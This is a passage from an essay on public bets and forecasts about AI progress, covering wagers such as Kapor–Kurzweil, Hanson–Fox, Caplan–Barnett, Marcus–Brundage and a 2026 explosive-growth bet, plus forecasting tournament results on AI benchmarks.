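In 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges, The Daily Dot asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil $20,000. To his credit, Kurzweil rejected the idea, even though accepting it would have helped him. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking, posted a transcript of a conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed.

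Forecasts of Kurzweil's chances differ. In October 2025, the 525 forecasters on Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a Metaculus question, gave his side an 85% chance. A few months earlier, the price on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* implied a 60% chance. That market resolves to yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil won, so traders also have to consider whether the committee will meet, agree on its procedures and finish in time. This may explain part of the gap, but so could the differences in who forecast and when.

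If Kurzweil wins with a language model, he will have been right about the date for a reason he didn't emphasise. Companies built these models by training them on huge amounts of text, without the map of the brain's methods that his case relied on. He did expect machines to read all human literature, but only after they had learned basic language. Kapor was right to doubt the brain-scanning route, but he also thought that printed matter contained too little about human experience. The five-minute results count against that view, though a two-hour test would be a much better check.

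### Hanson's bets on emulation

Robin Hanson has bet Joshua Fox that the first artificial general intelligence to dominate humans will consist mainly of brain emulations, or of systems closely based on them. The bet is at even odds, and the loser will owe whatever $3,000 invested in S&P 500-like funds on the day of the bet is then worth. At 7% annual growth, that would be nearly $23,000 after 30 years.

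Hanson starts from systems that have accumulated a lot of detail, such as bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes. People seldom redesign these from scratch, because adapting what already exists takes far less work. The human mind is another such system, and the world economy has adapted to human minds in many ways. He therefore expects new minds that inherit most of that detail to have a strong advantage over ones that engineers have to invent.

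The argument is plausible, but it doesn't lead only to emulation. Language models acquire much of the detail of human thought by learning from what people have written. Hanson was right in that respect that builders would inherit detail instead of inventing it, but nobody had to scan a brain. He and Fox later added a paragraph to help classify such cases. It describes a scale that runs from an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular brain to general algorithms like those in AI journals at the time of the bet. The winner is the person whose end of the scale is closer to what happens. Today's language models are much closer to general algorithms, which is Fox's end.

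Unlike the other wagers, this one has no deadline. It ends when non-biological intelligence of at least human level routinely controls more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting each brain as a certain amount of hardware. That could be long after the first such system appears. At 10 quadrillion operations a second per brain, the figure Horgan discussed, matching humanity's total would take about ten Nvidia H100 chips for every person on Earth. This estimate is rough because the bet counts logic-gate operations, and a chip performs many of those for each calculation.

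The bet has no deadline, so neither man can lose just because AI arrives slowly. If nobody ever builds human-level AI, the bet will never be settled. It tests which kind of human-level AI will come first, and evidence on that can build up before either kind exists. Nobody has yet emulated a worm, while companies have made rapid progress with AI that doesn't copy a brain.

Hanson and Fox also agreed to cancel the bet if its terms "make little sense" by then, for example if it has become too hard to say whether a system is general, whether it is based on emulation or what it controls. They promised to tolerate modest ambiguity. The clause is sensible, since neither man can picture that future clearly, but it gives the loser an excuse not to pay, which will be more tempting the more the shares have grown. The two men named no judge, and one reader commented that the bet depends entirely on mutual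 good faith. The reader suggested that by announcing it they were mainly vouching for each other's honesty.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question about Kapor and Kurzweil, has also bet against Hanson on whether emulations will come before AGI built from scratch. In October 2024, the 71 forecasters on Barnett's question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* gave Hanson a 3% chance. If the same figure applied to Hanson's bet with Fox, his expected loss would be $2,820 for every $3,000 staked. But Hanson made the bet with Fox before it was clear what language models could do, so 3% in 2024 doesn't mean that 50% was unreasonable at the time.

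### What a long bet can show

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who has recorded thousands of forecasts, examined the Long Bets site in 2017 and concluded that it had failed. His strongest criticism, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, concerns the money. The foundation invested the stakes conservatively and kept half of the growth to run the service, so he guessed that they might earn 3% a year at best. He assumed that the stock market would return 7%. A bettor with a chance *p* of winning would then raise more for charity by betting than by investing only if

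2*p* × 1.03^*t* > 1.07^*t*,

where *t* is the length of the bet in years. The 2 is there because the winner's charity gets both stakes.

| Length of bet | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% |
| 5 years | 60% |
| 10 years | 73% |
| 15 years | 89% |
| 18 years | 99% |
| More than 18 years | Not possible |

The Kapor–Kurzweil bet runs for 27 years, over which the combined $20,000 stake would grow to about $44,000 on Gwern's assumptions. Either man could have put his own $10,000 into shares and had about $62,000 for his charity without having to win a bet. Hanson and Fox avoided this problem by measuring their stakes in shares.

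This also makes a long bet less useful as evidence of what people believe. If a bet loses money even for someone who is certain of being right, those who take it must want something else, such as publicity or a public record of their view. They may still be sincere. Kapor and Kurzweil both wrote long, careful arguments, but nobody can infer from the stakes how confident they were.

Gwern also objects that Long Bets requires even odds. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely and someone who is certain of it can't bet against each other, although they disagree a lot. When Hanson announced his bet with Fox, he asked other people which side they would take, at what odds and for how much, because everyone would learn more from the odds that attract equal money on both sides than from one even bet.

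People also used the site very little. By February 2017 they had made 29 bets in 15 years, nine of which had finished. The investor Warren Buffett's bet that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds accounted for about $1 million of the $1.04 million outstanding. Gwern tried to bet against several of the predictions, including one man's forecast that technology for faxing solid objects, such as books and clothing, would exist by 2020. Of the four people Gwern approached, one had begun to negotiate when he wrote, and he reports in his summary that few or none of his offers were accepted.

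He also found that, among the expired predictions, more than three times as many were false as true. People on the site were supposed to make only predictions they would bet on at even odds, so at least half should have come true. Gwern judged the outcomes and left out the hardest cases, but the shortfall is large enough to suggest real overconfidence. The predictions covered many subjects besides AI, including physics and punctuation, so they don't show that believers in AI in particular are overconfident.

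His claim that the bets had changed no public discussion seems too harsh on the first bet. Forecasters and traders have used the rules Kapor and Kurzweil wrote in 2002 as a ready-made definition of the Turing test, and have argued about that target for years, even though there has been no official session.

A verdict may not end an argument. In 1995 Kevin Kelly, who later helped to start Long Bets, bet the writer Kirkpatrick Sale $1,000 that industrial civilisation would not collapse by 2020. Kelly recalled the bet in *Wanna Bet?*, the *Wired* article by Baer, Baker and colleagues on the launch of Long Bets. Their former editor, whom both men had accepted as judge, ruled narrowly for Kelly, but Sale rejected the decision.

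Levy and Chalmers, who won the two settled bets above, both bet that a breakthrough would not come by a deadline. If each bet had been a coin toss, the doubters would have won both a quarter of the time, so their two wins are weak evidence that doubters forecast better.

A long bet would be much more informative if both people published their odds every year or two. Levy did something like this when he wrote in 1976 that he could hold out for another decade, and again in 1978 when he admitted how much the programs had improved. Kapor and Kurzweil could each now name the odds at which they would accept a second bet on the 2029 test.

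## Short wagers on AI tasks and on the economy

Since 2021 people have also made bets on AI that run for only a few years, and several have already ended. Most of the early ones were about whether AI could do particular tasks. Some later ones are about jobs, company revenues and economic growth.

### A gold medal in mathematics

In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils. Christiano set out their forecasts a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

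Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. Christiano proposed that if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky should get one bit of "epistemic credit", meaning that someone who had weighted their opinions equally would now give Yudkowsky's twice the weight of Christiano's. The factor of two is the likelihood ratio, Yudkowsky's 16% divided by Christiano's 8%. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 92 to 84, so Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit. One reader thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much, since neither man had spent long on the question, and suggested raising it by 5%. Christiano more or less agreed, and described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

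In July 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that IMO coordinators had given a version of its Gemini model 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. OpenAI also claimed a gold-level result, but Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the company had evaluated its model itself and had not entered the competition. Christiano accepted that an AI had won gold. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had forecast it well. If we take Yudkowsky's figure as 16%, his Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, and both would have done much better by saying 50%.

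Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests. He defined this as Problem 6, except in years when the subjects of the problems made Problem 3 a better choice. The exception applied in 2024, when Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. DeepMind's systems solved Problem 6 that year, although they took longer than contestants are allowed, but they failed to solve Problem 3. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that the only problem OpenAI's model missed in 2025 was Problem 6, which Google's model also missed. Christiano was therefore right about the hardest problem, but he gained no credit over Yudkowsky, who had given no probability for it.

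Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress, because the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Christiano had expected luck to matter, since an AI had four chances to get an easy set of problems, but bad luck is only a small part of why his 8% forecast failed. By Epoch AI's account, AI systems could already solve problems of gold-medal difficulty before the 2025 contest, and in 2021 he had thought this unlikely.

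Unlike most bettors, he publicly wrote down beforehand how the result would change his mind. An AI gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

### Pictures of a llama, and an economics exam

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader, Vitor, $100 that AI image generators would be able to follow complicated descriptions within three years. At the time, a generator asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought truly solving this problem was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general intelligence.

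Alexander gives the terms of his bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, he would choose the best available image generator and have it make ten pictures for each of five descriptions, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. He would win if, for at least three of the descriptions, at least one picture was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen would judge any dispute.

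Three months later Alexander announced that he had won. His readers disagreed so strongly that Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff grade the pictures. The staff accepted only one of the three pictures that Alexander had counted as successes. They rejected the other two because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and the farmer's basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and left the bet open.

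| Date | Image generator | Alexander's count | Surge's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | – |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | – | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | – |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | – |

Before the January 2024 grading, traders on prediction markets gave a 62% chance that Chen would find three correct pictures. He found two, and some of the traders abused him. In June 2025 Gwern ruled for Alexander. He was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

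The bet's terms were lenient, so the strict grading made the final result more convincing. A generator with a 10% chance of getting each picture right would have a 65% chance of getting at least one right in ten tries, and so about a 77% chance of succeeding on three or more descriptions. The June 2025 pictures were all correct on the first try, which is much stronger evidence. But when Alexander asked for a harder scene, with a fox, a raven, a key and a newspaper, the same model made mistakes. Vitor lost the bet, but he could still say that the general problem was unsolved.

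Bryan Caplan bet against AI in January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. By 30 January 2029, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI chosen by his opponent, Matthew Barnett, and mark its answers as he would a student's. The AI gets one attempt at each exam. Barnett wins $500 if it gets at least an A− on five of the six. Otherwise, Caplan keeps the $500 that Barnett paid in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam or its marking was unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace the exam with an earlier one.

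The bet started going badly for Caplan after about three months. On the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan admitted in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years. He didn't concede, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

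In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked the answers himself and also gave an A, but he wasn't yet sure that AI was good enough to win the bet. Winning requires an A on at least five of six exams. An AI with an 80% chance of an A on each exam would win only 66% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would win 89% of the time.

Caplan at first suspected that his own blog post had leaked the answers into GPT-4's training data, so a new exam from autumn 2023 was a better test. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A. The choice of professor still mattered a lot, and Caplan would have seemed to be winning if Barnett had bet on the economist Steven Landsburg's exams. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023), on Landsburg's blog The Big Questions, reports that in April 2023 GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions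 from his final exams at the University of Rochester.

### Seven events and ten tasks

Less than a year before he bet on AI passing exams, Barnett had been betting against rapid progress. In April 2022 an online post claimed a more than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of them would happen in time:

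- a score above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- a score above 80% on competition-level programming problems
- a gold medal at the IMO
- a training run on $1 billion worth of hardware, or one using more than 10³⁰ calculations
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at about human speed
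- Tesla self-driving software that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered even odds for a deadline at the start of 2026. For the start of 2030 they would risk $1,000 to win $3,000, which implies a 25% chance that they were right. Several readers objected that this did not contradict the post, because someone who sees a 30% chance of danger doesn't have to be 75% sure that two of these events will happen by 2030. Another reader pointed out that an opponent would tie up $3,000 for nearly eight years to gain $1,000, a return of less than 4% a year. Barnett replied that the events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI was close should find them very likely.

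Two people accepted the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, days after the release of GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December, although neither had to pay until two of the events had happened. The concessions proved sound, since by January 2026 AI had won IMO gold and OpenAI had reported a score of about 95% on a sample of the MATH problems. In February 2025, however, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still gave the pair an 8% chance of winning under the original terms.

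In his retrospective, Barnett called it a really bad bet even for someone who expects AGI to take a long time. He had thought guessing would score 20% on MMLU, but it scores 25%, and the existing trend already pointed to scores above 90% within a few years. The structure of the bet was also against him, because he could think each of the seven events unlikely and still probably lose. If each had an independent 25% chance, the chance of at least two, enough for him to lose, would be 56%.

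In May 2022, after Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, Gary Marcus offered him a similar bet, for $100,000, on five tasks. AI would have to follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Musk would have won if AI managed any three. In 2024 Marcus offered to bet $1 million against Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Musk took neither bet. He might have won the first, since forecasters on Metaculus in January 2025 gave a 96% chance that AI would manage at least three of Marcus's tasks before 2030.

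Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did bet with Marcus. The terms appear in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024. They dropped the kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on robot hardware, and settled on ten tasks:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
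| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The best humans | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn proofs into a form software can check |

If AI can do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage should expect a gain only if he is more than 91% sure of winning (20,000 divided by 22,000). AI can fail at most two tasks, so it must succeed on at least one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. If it were certain to do the other seven, and these three had equal and independent chances, each would need a chance of about 55% for Brundage to have a 91% chance of winning.

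The judges can count a task that nobody has tried if they think it was feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but they can't count ten completely separate systems. The proof task was loosened after a mathematician objected. It now requires getting 20 out of 20 papers right, using only material that existing software libraries cover or nearly cover.

Marcus and Brundage later added a warning that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not Marcus's. Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning for the bet to be worth taking, so he could take it while thinking that Brundage will probably win. Both men promised to donate their full stake whatever happens, so the result determines only who picks the charities.

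In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, which implied an expected loss of about $16,000 for Brundage's side. That forecast is now 21 months old, and AI has improved a great deal since, so it is a poor guide to the current odds. When Ajeya Cotra graded her own milestones in August 2026, the results were encouraging for Brundage on the proof task, but less so on the most creative tasks. Marcus's best chance probably still lies in the three tasks that require prize-winning work, two of which the judges will have to assess by taste.

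### From tasks to the economy

One reader of Caplan's exam bet complained that passing exams has no economic use, except to students who want to cheat. After his offer in 2022, Barnett made the related point that he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on a handful of benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy, so he could lose on the benchmarks without giving up his view of the economy. A model may also score well on a faulty benchmark because the questions were in its training data.

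*AI and the Economy*, by Kling, quotes the writer Freddie deBoer, who preferred economic measures because he considered them more or less objective, whereas terms such as AGI let people change the criteria later. Statistical agencies publish unemployment and GDP figures on a schedule, regardless of who has bet on them. But companies take years to adopt a new technology, and a recession or a new law can also change these figures. An AI able to do most office work might appear in 2028 and barely affect the unemployment rate by February 2029, so the delay favours the doubter in a short bet.

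Even a clear economic measure can fail to capture the disagreement. In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who wants communities to organise against AI companies, bet the trader Marcus Abramovitch that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. According to *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Ellen risked $5,000 to win $25,000. He thought he had about a 25% chance and Abramovitch thought it was about 4%, so both expected to gain. They defined a crash as revenue falling below set levels at two or more of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. By early 2026 a reader calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned more than the thresholds for the whole year, and Abramovitch agreed and asked for his money. Because the thresholds were for total revenue, a crash later in 2026 would no longer have helped Ellen.

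Caplan and Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid this by relying on judgement. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times or at most half its 2024 level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of about 7% a year. The test is what output "conceptually" was, regardless of official figures, and Caplan has promised to count activity such as autonomous AIs building in outer space. This covers some strange futures that official statistics might miss, but it also makes Caplan the judge of his own bet.

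### Seventeen conditions for a normal economy

In February 2026 deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not seriously disrupt the US economy within three years. DeBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, argued that people who make extraordinary claims should carry the burden of proof, and that "tomorrow will be mostly like today" is always the safest assumption. He would win only if all 17 of his conditions held on 14 February 2029. Traders on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* have priced each one separately. These are eight of them, with prices from April 2026:

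| Condition | Price |
|---|---|
| Gini coefficient (a measure of income inequality) below 0.60 | 92% |
| Unemployment no higher than 18% | 89% |
| S&P 500 share index between 60% lower and 225% higher | 87% |
| Employment in professional and business services down by no more than 35% | 87% |
| GDP between 30% lower and 35% higher | 86% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers down by no more than 45% | 85% |
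| Productivity growth no more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years | 78% |
| No occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |

These limits are very wide. US unemployment reached about 10% after the 2008 financial crisis and 15% in the 2020 pandemic, so deBoer could win even if unemployment rose higher than in either crisis. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of deBoer's main targets, warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Most of that range would still satisfy the bet's unemployment condition.

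But deBoer loses if any one of the 17 conditions fails. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all would hold would be 0.9 to the 17th power, or about 17%. Multiplying the April prices instead gives 8%.

The conditions are not independent. A depression would make several fail at once, and so would an AI boom. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an upheaval that makes all 17 fail, and that otherwise none of them fails. Each condition would then be 90% likely to hold, and so would the whole set. The same individual prices are therefore compatible with anything from a poor bet to a very good one, depending on how strongly the failures are correlated. The whole set can't be more likely to hold than its least likely condition, so at the April prices its probability is at most 71%. In late February the price on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott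 Alexander?* was 61%, so traders evidently expected most of the failures to happen together.

Some traders thought this was much too low. One gave every condition except the one about occupations at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. An 11% chance of unemployment above 18% looks high, but traders have little reason to correct it because doing so would tie up their play money for three years. If the 16 conditions other than occupations are independent and each has a 99% chance of holding, there is an 85% chance that they all hold, and most of the remaining doubt is about occupations.

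That condition is ambiguous because the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs both into about 20 broad groups and into more than 800 detailed occupations, and deBoer didn't say which he meant. A broad group such as sales is very unlikely to lose half its jobs in three years, but a small occupation might. One trader gave interpreters and translators as an example. If "category" includes detailed occupations, deBoer could lose the bet even if the economy is normal by every other measure he chose.

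Another trader had the opposite complaint, that growth just under the limits would be unprecedented but still count as a win for deBoer. This is right about several individual conditions, but less so about the whole set. GDP could rise by 34% without breaking the productivity limit only if people worked about 12% more hours, which is hard to imagine in three years. In an AI boom, the productivity limit would therefore help Alexander more than the GDP limit.

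According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), Alexander balked and proposed a term of ten years instead of three. DeBoer saw this as retreating from an extravagant claim to a safer one. His criticism has some merit, since Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*. But that group had since postponed the rapid advance in its scenario, so a bet ending in February 2029 could have ended before the advance began. The odds were also poor for Alexander, who would have lost $1,100 on average by accepting if the stakes were equal and the market's 61% was right.

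### The growth bet of August 2026

The largest of these bets began on 14 August 2026, when the economist Benjamin Moll posted a proposal on X. Within about a day, five people had agreed on terms, which they recorded in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on explosive growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll put up $40,000 against MacAskill, and Andrew Ho put up $200,000 against the other two. The totals are $60,000 for explosive growth and $240,000 against it, which implies a 20% probability of explosive growth.

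The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest figure for any quarter up to a year earlier. The economy would have to gain the whole 15% within about a year, but it has usually grown by around 2% a year.

| Clause | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Data | The official quarterly series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) decides |
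| Rebound | Growth counts from the previous peak, so recovery from a slump doesn't count |
| Population | Only humans count, even if official statistics start to include AI systems |
| Timing | The bet ends as soon as a BEA release shows the required growth, or in early 2034 |
| Revisions | If a release shows 14.5–15.5%, the BEA's third estimate decides; later revisions don't reopen the bet |
| Payment | Stakes rise with consumer prices from August 2026 |
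| Escrow | None; the five rely on honour and reputation |
| Disputes | A neutral arbiter, whom they have yet to choose |

The rebound clause matters most. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a slump and is back at 100 a year later. It has grown by 17.6%, but it is only level with its old peak, so nobody wins. The clause also makes the target harder to reach after a mild recession. If output had fallen to 95, it would have to grow by 21% in a year, to 115.

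The humans-only clause protects the side betting on fast growth. If statisticians counted a few hundred million AI systems as part of the population, measured output per person could halve during a boom. The clause on revisions protects both sides from a first estimate that barely reaches or just misses 15%. Outside that narrow range, the first release settles the bet even if the BEA later revises the figure.

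The name of the bet mentions AI, but no clause requires AI to cause the growth. That hardly matters if the fast-growth side wins, since it is difficult to think of anything else that could produce such growth. It matters more if that side loses, because the bet tests for explosive growth, and AI could have very large effects without causing it. For example, growth of 10% a year from now until the end of 2033 would double output per person and transform the country, but Moll and Ho would still win because growth would never reach 15% in one year.

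Without escrow, nobody has to lock money away for seven years, but Albanie and Cohen are trusting Ho to pay $200,000 in an economy that may have changed radically. If they win, they will probably be richer along with everyone else, so each dollar they gain will be worth less to them than a dollar they lose in an ordinary 2034. Someone who cares about this would want a chance of winning somewhat above 20% before taking their side. MacAskill's $40,000 would go to a charity, chosen by Moll, that works on AI safety or similar risks and might value the money more in such a world.

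MacAskill presumably thinks explosive growth is more than 20% likely. If he gives it 30% and Moll gives it 5%, seven years without it would favour Moll's estimate by only 1.4 to 1, whereas explosive growth within that time would favour MacAskill's by 6 to 1.

### Who has won so far

| Bet | Expected more from AI | Expected less | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Yudkowsky won |
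| Complicated pictures by June 2025 | Alexander | Vitor | Alexander won |
| Two of seven events | Two readers | Barnett and Besiroglu | The readers won by concession |
| Economics exams by January 2029 | Barnett | Caplan | Open, with Barnett well ahead |
| Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Brundage | Marcus | Open |
| Explosive growth by the end of 2033 | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | Moll and Ho | Open |
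| World output by 2044 | Karnofsky | Caplan | Open |

The people who expected more from AI have won all three of the finished task bets. None of the bets on growth has ended, and deBoer's was never made.

Three wins out of three are less impressive than they look, because a bet that something will happen by a deadline can end early only if it happens. If ten such bets were made at fair, even odds and all ran for ten years, the believers might have won two or three after five years, while the doubters could not yet have won any. A count of only the finished bets, made before most of the deadlines have passed, will therefore show the believers ahead. This bias doesn't account for the wins on the pictures and the IMO medal, which came close to their deadlines. But the three wins should count as fewer than three independent successes, because they all depended on the same few companies greatly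 improving their models between 2022 and 2025.

The bettors also chose their bets. Barnett was surprised that more people didn't take his 2022 offer, because its terms were so poor for him. A doubter who had checked the trend on MMLU would have made a different offer, or none, and would not appear in the table. Musk and Alexander each turned down a bet with a prominent doubter, so those disagreements aren't in the table either.

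It is also hard to sort the bettors into camps. Christiano lost the IMO bet as the doubter, but he thought there was a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and Yudkowsky won it even though he forecast that AI would probably fail. In 2022, Barnett bet against people who expected faster progress than he did, and lost. Nine months after making that bet, he bet on faster progress against Caplan. Caplan may lose the exam bet in 2029 if AI turns out to be good at economics, then win his end-of-the-world bets a year later if humanity survives.

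## Tournaments, expert surveys and prediction markets

Few people have bet on AI, and few of their bets have ended, so bets can't show whether experts in general expect too much or too little. Finding out requires asking many people the same questions and recording their answers. Researchers and websites have done this for years, and the dates of some forecasts have now passed.

### Pooling many forecasts

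A tournament scores its entrants, and a market combines its traders' views in a price. In a survey, researchers ask a defined group, such as everyone who published at a certain conference, when they expect various events, and report the median. They usually don't score anybody. Traders on Kalshi use real money, unlike those on Manifold. Metaculus is a hybrid. Its users stake nothing, but the site scores them and publishes a combined forecast that they can update for years.

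Pooling many questions and forecasters has advantages over a bet between two people. An organiser with dozens of questions can check whether someone's 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, and individual errors partly cancel when dozens of people's forecasts are combined. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But taking the median doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, and forecasters have shared some large errors about AI.

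Pooling forecasts also has drawbacks. Two bettors can negotiate terms until both agree that they capture the dispute, but a tournament entrant must accept the organiser's wording. Survey respondents face no penalty for careless answers, though some take care. Experts on the institute's standing panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

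A market price comes without an explanation, but it is hard to beat on short-term questions. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of human and AI forecasters, includes questions for which entrants can see the market price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters scored worse than that price and none reliably beat it.

### Steinhardt's four benchmarks

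In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, launched a contest to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind. They gave a probability distribution for each score, so he could check their ranges as well as their central estimates. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

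| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast startling, because the best system in 2021 scored 6.9%. The altered images were the only test on which progress was slower than the forecasters expected.

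The size and direction of the MATH error depended on a single day. Google published its Minerva model's 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecast came due. Until then the record was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, and a grader might have concluded that the forecasters expected too much from AI. The forecasters would still have misjudged the pace of progress, but the error wouldn't have affected their scores for another year.

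Small prizes, which averaged about $20 per person per question, may explain part of the miss, as may Hypermind's software, which limited how wide some distributions could be. But Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast. Eli Lifland, who entered the contest and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought Minerva's score would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the software's limits.

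Some forecasters did much better the next year. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts he had published in July 2022, so he had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. The Metaculus forecast did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, and the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

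*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the follow-up as evidence that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. Steinhardt had suspected this in 2022, partly from informal conversations, but he concluded the opposite in 2023 because experts who gave numerical forecasts, with a small reward for accuracy, did better than the generalist forecasters.

### Experts against superforecasters

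The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, tested the same comparison on more questions. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, most of whom had earned that title through their accuracy in an earlier geopolitical tournament. Between June and October they made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade each other. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to come due. On AI, the two groups gave these probabilities to what happened:

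| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

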